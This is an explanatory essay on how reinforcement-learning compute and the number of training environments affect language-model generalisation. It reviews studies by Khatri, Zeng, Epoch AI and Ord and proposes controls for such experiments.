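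To decide what to vary, Meulemans and colleagues count the possible policies in the simplest case, where a policy picks one action for every combination of a state and a game. With $|A|$ actions, $|S|$ states and $|G|$ games, there are $|A|^{|S||G|}$ policies. Four actions, ten states and three games give about $10^{18}$ policies. Doubling the number of actions raises this to about $10^{27}$, while doubling the number of states raises it to about $10^{36}$. Real difficulty should grow far more slowly, because a network can treat similar states alike, but the count is a reason to test states, games and actions in separate experiments. The number of other players can also be varied.

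A commenter on the post also considers the length of the task, and argues that longer tasks are not always harder. For example, a chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game that they would have won with more time to think. If the commenter is right, a single measure of complexity may be hard to find.

Meulemans and colleagues expect out-of-distribution generalisation to be much harder to measure than in-distribution generalisation. An experimenter could choose test tasks close to the training distribution, but that requires a meaningful measure of distance between tasks, which they think could be a research project of its own. The experimenter could instead choose tasks of practical importance, but would have to argue that the tasks matter and that they are out of distribution. The latter is easy to argue if the experimenter keeps certain colours and objects out of training. There may be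 no amount of compute that reaches the threshold on such tasks, in which case $C^*$ does not exist. The researchers would then study in-distribution generalisation until someone makes more progress.

They also warn that the form of a scaling law could depend heavily on the definition of sufficient performance, and recommend trying several definitions. They are unsure whether clean scaling laws exist.

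### A curve fitted to in-distribution problems

A much larger study took the in-distribution route. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train language models by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. They describe the pass rate $R$ after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

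$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

They held out 1,000 randomly chosen problems from a set of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 training steps, they sampled 16 answers to each held-out problem and averaged the pass rate. Each curve uses one model and one set of training problems, so more compute means more passes over the same problems.

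The curve predicts this score well. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, closely matched the rest of the run and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same data, predicted a ceiling of 100%.

The fits also help identify methods that start slowly but finish better. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for a batch size of 768 has reached 90% of its eventual gain, while the curve for a batch size of 2,048 has reached only 37%. But the larger batch has a ceiling of 64.5%, against 61.0% for the smaller one. This difference in ceilings is probably real, since the ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points either way in three repeats of the smaller-batch run.

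Khatri and colleagues leave open how well these gains carry over to tests from other sources. They found that higher in-distribution scores generally went with higher scores on outside benchmarks such as AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks even as their in-distribution scores kept rising. Larger models, longer answers and fewer answers cut off at the length limit also seemed to help generalisation.

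They argue that outside benchmarks may be the wrong measure for studying predictable scaling. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms with little compute. But a developer deciding when to stop training needs to know how well the model will do on the tasks users bring, which the in-distribution curve doesn't measure. Even AIME differs only modestly from the training data of a model trained on mathematics.

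### Two curves and two training budgets

An invented example shows how much the choice of test can matter. Suppose a model's in-distribution pass rate follows the curve above with $R_0 = 30\%$, $A = 70\%$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 8$ and $B = 1$, where compute is in thousands of GPU-hours. Its pass rate on an out-of-distribution test follows the same kind of curve, but with $R_0 = 20\%$, $A = 40\%$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 2$ and $B = 2$.

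| Thousands of GPU-hours | In-distribution pass rate | Out-of-distribution pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 36.0% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| 32 | 62.0% | 39.9% |
| 64 | 65.6% | 40.0% |
| 128 | 67.6% | 40.0% |

The developer is willing to double the budget whenever doubling adds at least 3 points. Judged by the in-distribution test, training should continue to 64,000 GPU-hours, because doubling to that budget adds 3.6 points and the next doubling adds only 2. Judged by the out-of-distribution test, it should stop at 4,000 GPU-hours, one-sixteenth of that budget, because doubling to 8,000 adds only 2.8 points.

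The larger budget is right if users will bring more problems like those in training. If their problems will be like those in the other test, the remaining 60,000 GPU-hours are better used elsewhere, such as on different training tasks. Scores on a third test might flatten later or begin to fall, so the developer should choose a test that resembles the intended use. The test should also be large, because with 1,000 questions and one answer to each, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is too much for a 3-point rule.

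### More steps, more tasks or more environments

The flat curve in the example comes from training longer on the same tasks. A developer could also add new tasks in the same environment, or add new environments. Suppose an agent trains on 100 purchases from a simulated shopping website. The developer could repeat those purchases, add 900 others from the same shop, or add a library catalogue and a travel agency with their own rules and commands.

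*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have used the term "environment scaling" for all three. It counts an environment as new only if it changes the rules, such as the available actions, their effects or what the agent can observe. Keeping the three apart matters because a benefit from new rules is not evidence that another thousand purchases would help.

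The transfer tables of Xi and colleagues compare training in different single environments, but they do not show how performance changes as the number of environments grows. Procgen's curves show the effect of varying the number of levels within one game. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the number of environments most directly.

### From one environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 small environments by hand. Each has a program that generates endless problems of adjustable difficulty and another that checks the answers. The tasks include sorting a list and solving a Sudoku, and the model has to work out each answer without running code.

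They reserved 50 randomly chosen environments for testing and generated 50 problems from each, 2,500 in total. They built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, with each set including all the smaller ones. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm, and the set of 16 added tasks such as finding shortest paths. They trained four starting models on each set, using the same training setup.

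All four models became more accurate on the reserved environments with each larger set. A lack of problems can't explain this, since the multiplication program alone can generate as many as needed. This is therefore good evidence that variety matters separately from the number of tasks.

This result is weaker evidence about how much each additional environment helps. There was only one set of environments of each size, so the difference between 1 and 4 environments also reflects which ones were chosen. A different set of four, with less arithmetic, might have given better or worse results.

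Larger training sets are also more likely to contain environments that closely resemble the test environments. The test environments include SkyscraperPuzzle, CountdownClose and MinimumSpanningTree. The training set of 256 environments includes SkyscraperSumPuzzle, CountdownEqual and MinimumSpanningTreeCounting, none of which is in the set of 16. Some of the gain from 16 to 256 could therefore come from practice on similar problems. One remedy is to group similar environments and reserve whole groups for testing.

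Zeng and colleagues also trained on all 400 environments and tested on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that was improving little with further training on its original 136,000 problems. About 1,100 GPU-hours of training in the new environments raised its average benchmark score by 3.37 points, while 3,600 GPU-hours of continued training on the original problems raised it by 0.49.

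This suggests that extra training steps on the old tasks had become a poor use of compute for that model. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments, because the new training also adjusted difficulty as the model improved, and that adjustment matters by itself. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty, the models consistently did worse than those trained with adjustment, even though the fixed range included every level the adjusted training had reached.

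### Other experiments with more environments

Three studies from 2026 also report gains from more environments, but with fewer controls. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes training three Qwen3 models to use software tools in 50, 75 or all 85 of its environments, using the same procedure each time. The smaller sets were random samples. Scores on multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v3, an outside test of calls to software functions, rose with each increase in the number of environments.

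*EnvFactory* reports diminishing returns from adding environments because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second added 10, so the first would probably help more even if every environment were equally useful. The number of tasks may also have increased with the number of environments. The full set has 2,575 tasks, or about 30 per environment. If the smaller sets had the same ratio, the number of tasks rose from about 1,500 to 2,575, and either increase could explain the gain.

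*Agent-World* (2026) varies the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, each with a database and tools for using it. The average score on four public benchmark domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains as the number grew. Part of this increase may come from having any practice with tools, because an agent with no training environments has had none. A curve starting at 10 environments would make it easier to separate this effect from the benefit of more environments.

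The same system also tests the agent in held-out environments and generates new training tasks in those where the agent does worst. This may be a good way to train, but those environments are then no longer held out, so fresh tasks in the next round measure generalisation to new tasks in a familiar environment.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better on mathematics, which was outside the training domain, when trained on the synthetic problems. The number of problems can't explain the advantage, since the synthetic set was smaller. But the two sets also differ in where the problems came from and what they require, so the advantage may not come from the number of environments.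 Comparing 20,000 synthetic problems from one environment with 20,000 from four would test that more directly.

### What to hold fixed

If $N$ is the number of environments, $K$ the number of tasks in each, $P$ the number of passes over the tasks and $\ell$ the average compute per task attempt, the total compute is roughly

$$C = N \times K \times P \times \ell.$$

With a fixed budget, increasing $N$ means reducing something else. These three designs have the same number of task attempts:

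| Design | Environments | Tasks in each | Passes | Distinct tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| B | 40 | 1,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| C | 40 | 250 | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Comparing A with C isolates the effect of the number of environments. If B beats A, the reason could be more environments, more distinct tasks or less repetition.

The mix of subjects also has to stay the same. If the 10 environments are all arithmetic and the other 30 include programming, a gain on a programming test may come from programming practice. The experimenter can fix the share of each subject, draw several random sets of each size, and average the results.

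Experimenters also need to control for difficulty, because GRPO and similar methods learn nothing from problems that the model always or never solves. They can select tasks that the starting model solves at similar rates, and report how many tasks the model still solves on some attempts but not others as training continues.

Training runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. Zeng and colleagues' training method discards problems on which every attempt gets the same reward, and replaces them until it has enough. If a model trains on a single environment that becomes too easy, each step requires generating more text. Attempts also differ in length, so experimenters should count the compute for all generated text, including discarded attempts.

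Running several combinations of $N$ and $K$ would help answer a question from a commenter on Meulemans and colleagues' post, who asks how many extra problems make up for less diversity among them. The commenter suggests a first experiment that takes little compute, using short random programs that output sequences. Researchers would train small models on sequences from different numbers of programs, then fine-tune them on real text or code. They could then work out how many extra sequences make up for having fewer programs. Measuring the diversity of real tasks would still be difficult, since two environments with different names may teach nearly the same skill.

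### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

The choice of test also affects estimates of progress across the field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, using only the data up to a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test. For the first three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration.

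Epoch AI suggests that the difference may come from the test conditions. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where computers can easily check answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

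This fits the idea that reinforcement learning helps most on tasks similar to those in training, but the evidence is limited. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change. Reasoning models also brought more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Running WeirdML V2 again with tools and more attempts would be a useful check. If progress also accelerated under those conditions, the test conditions would explain much of the difference.

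### How much does more reinforcement learning buy?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated in late 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning brings poor returns. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. One plots AIME scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots them against the compute used for inference (generating the answers). Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%.

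Each tenfold increase in inference compute raised the score by about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it by about 16. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

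Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Two earlier studies suggest that a gain of that size would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning again needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Scaling reinforcement learning had still been worthwhile because it started from a tiny share of total compute, but Ord expected increases that added little to that total to run out soon.

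The million-fold figure depends heavily on the slope. If better methods doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, the estimate of 10,000 would fall to 100 and the estimate of 1,000,000 to 1,000.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that such improvements are likely. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost, and developers have since improved their algorithms and built better and more varied environments. As an example, it cites Khatri and colleagues, whose method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. However, that comparison uses problems held out from the training set, so it does not show that the slope would double on AIME or any other outside test.

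Epoch AI notes that the o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, although Ord's paper reproduces a later version with relative numbers. Since o3, developers have put much of their effort into applying reinforcement learning to new domains, so a mathematics test could miss most of the benefit.

Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret. Ord observes that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5, as expected if each new model had ten times more reinforcement learning than the last. But the models may also differ in their pretraining, data and algorithms, any of which could make a model more efficient. For GPT-5, the tenfold increase is a guess based on this pattern, so it isn't independent evidence for the pattern.

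The slope may be shallow partly because of the choice of test. In the comments on *How well does RL scale?*, Ord's online version of the paper, a reader named Jacob suggests that the curve could flatten as the model overfits to training tasks that don't match the benchmark. More and better training data could then make the curve steeper.

Ord's reply gives another partial explanation, based on answer length. During DeepSeek R1's training, answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps $n$, total compute grows as $n^2$, so 100 times more compute buys only 10 times more steps. A score that rises in proportion to $\log n$ would then have half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute as when plotted against $\log n$.

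A developer could test these explanations using saved checkpoints from one long run, which keeps the pretrained model and the algorithm the same. The developer would run each checkpoint on several tests, some close to the training tasks and some far from them, with the same limit on answer length. If scores rose much more slowly with training compute on the distant tests, a mismatch between the training and test tasks would be a likely cause. A second run with the same compute but more environments would show whether variety makes scores rise faster.
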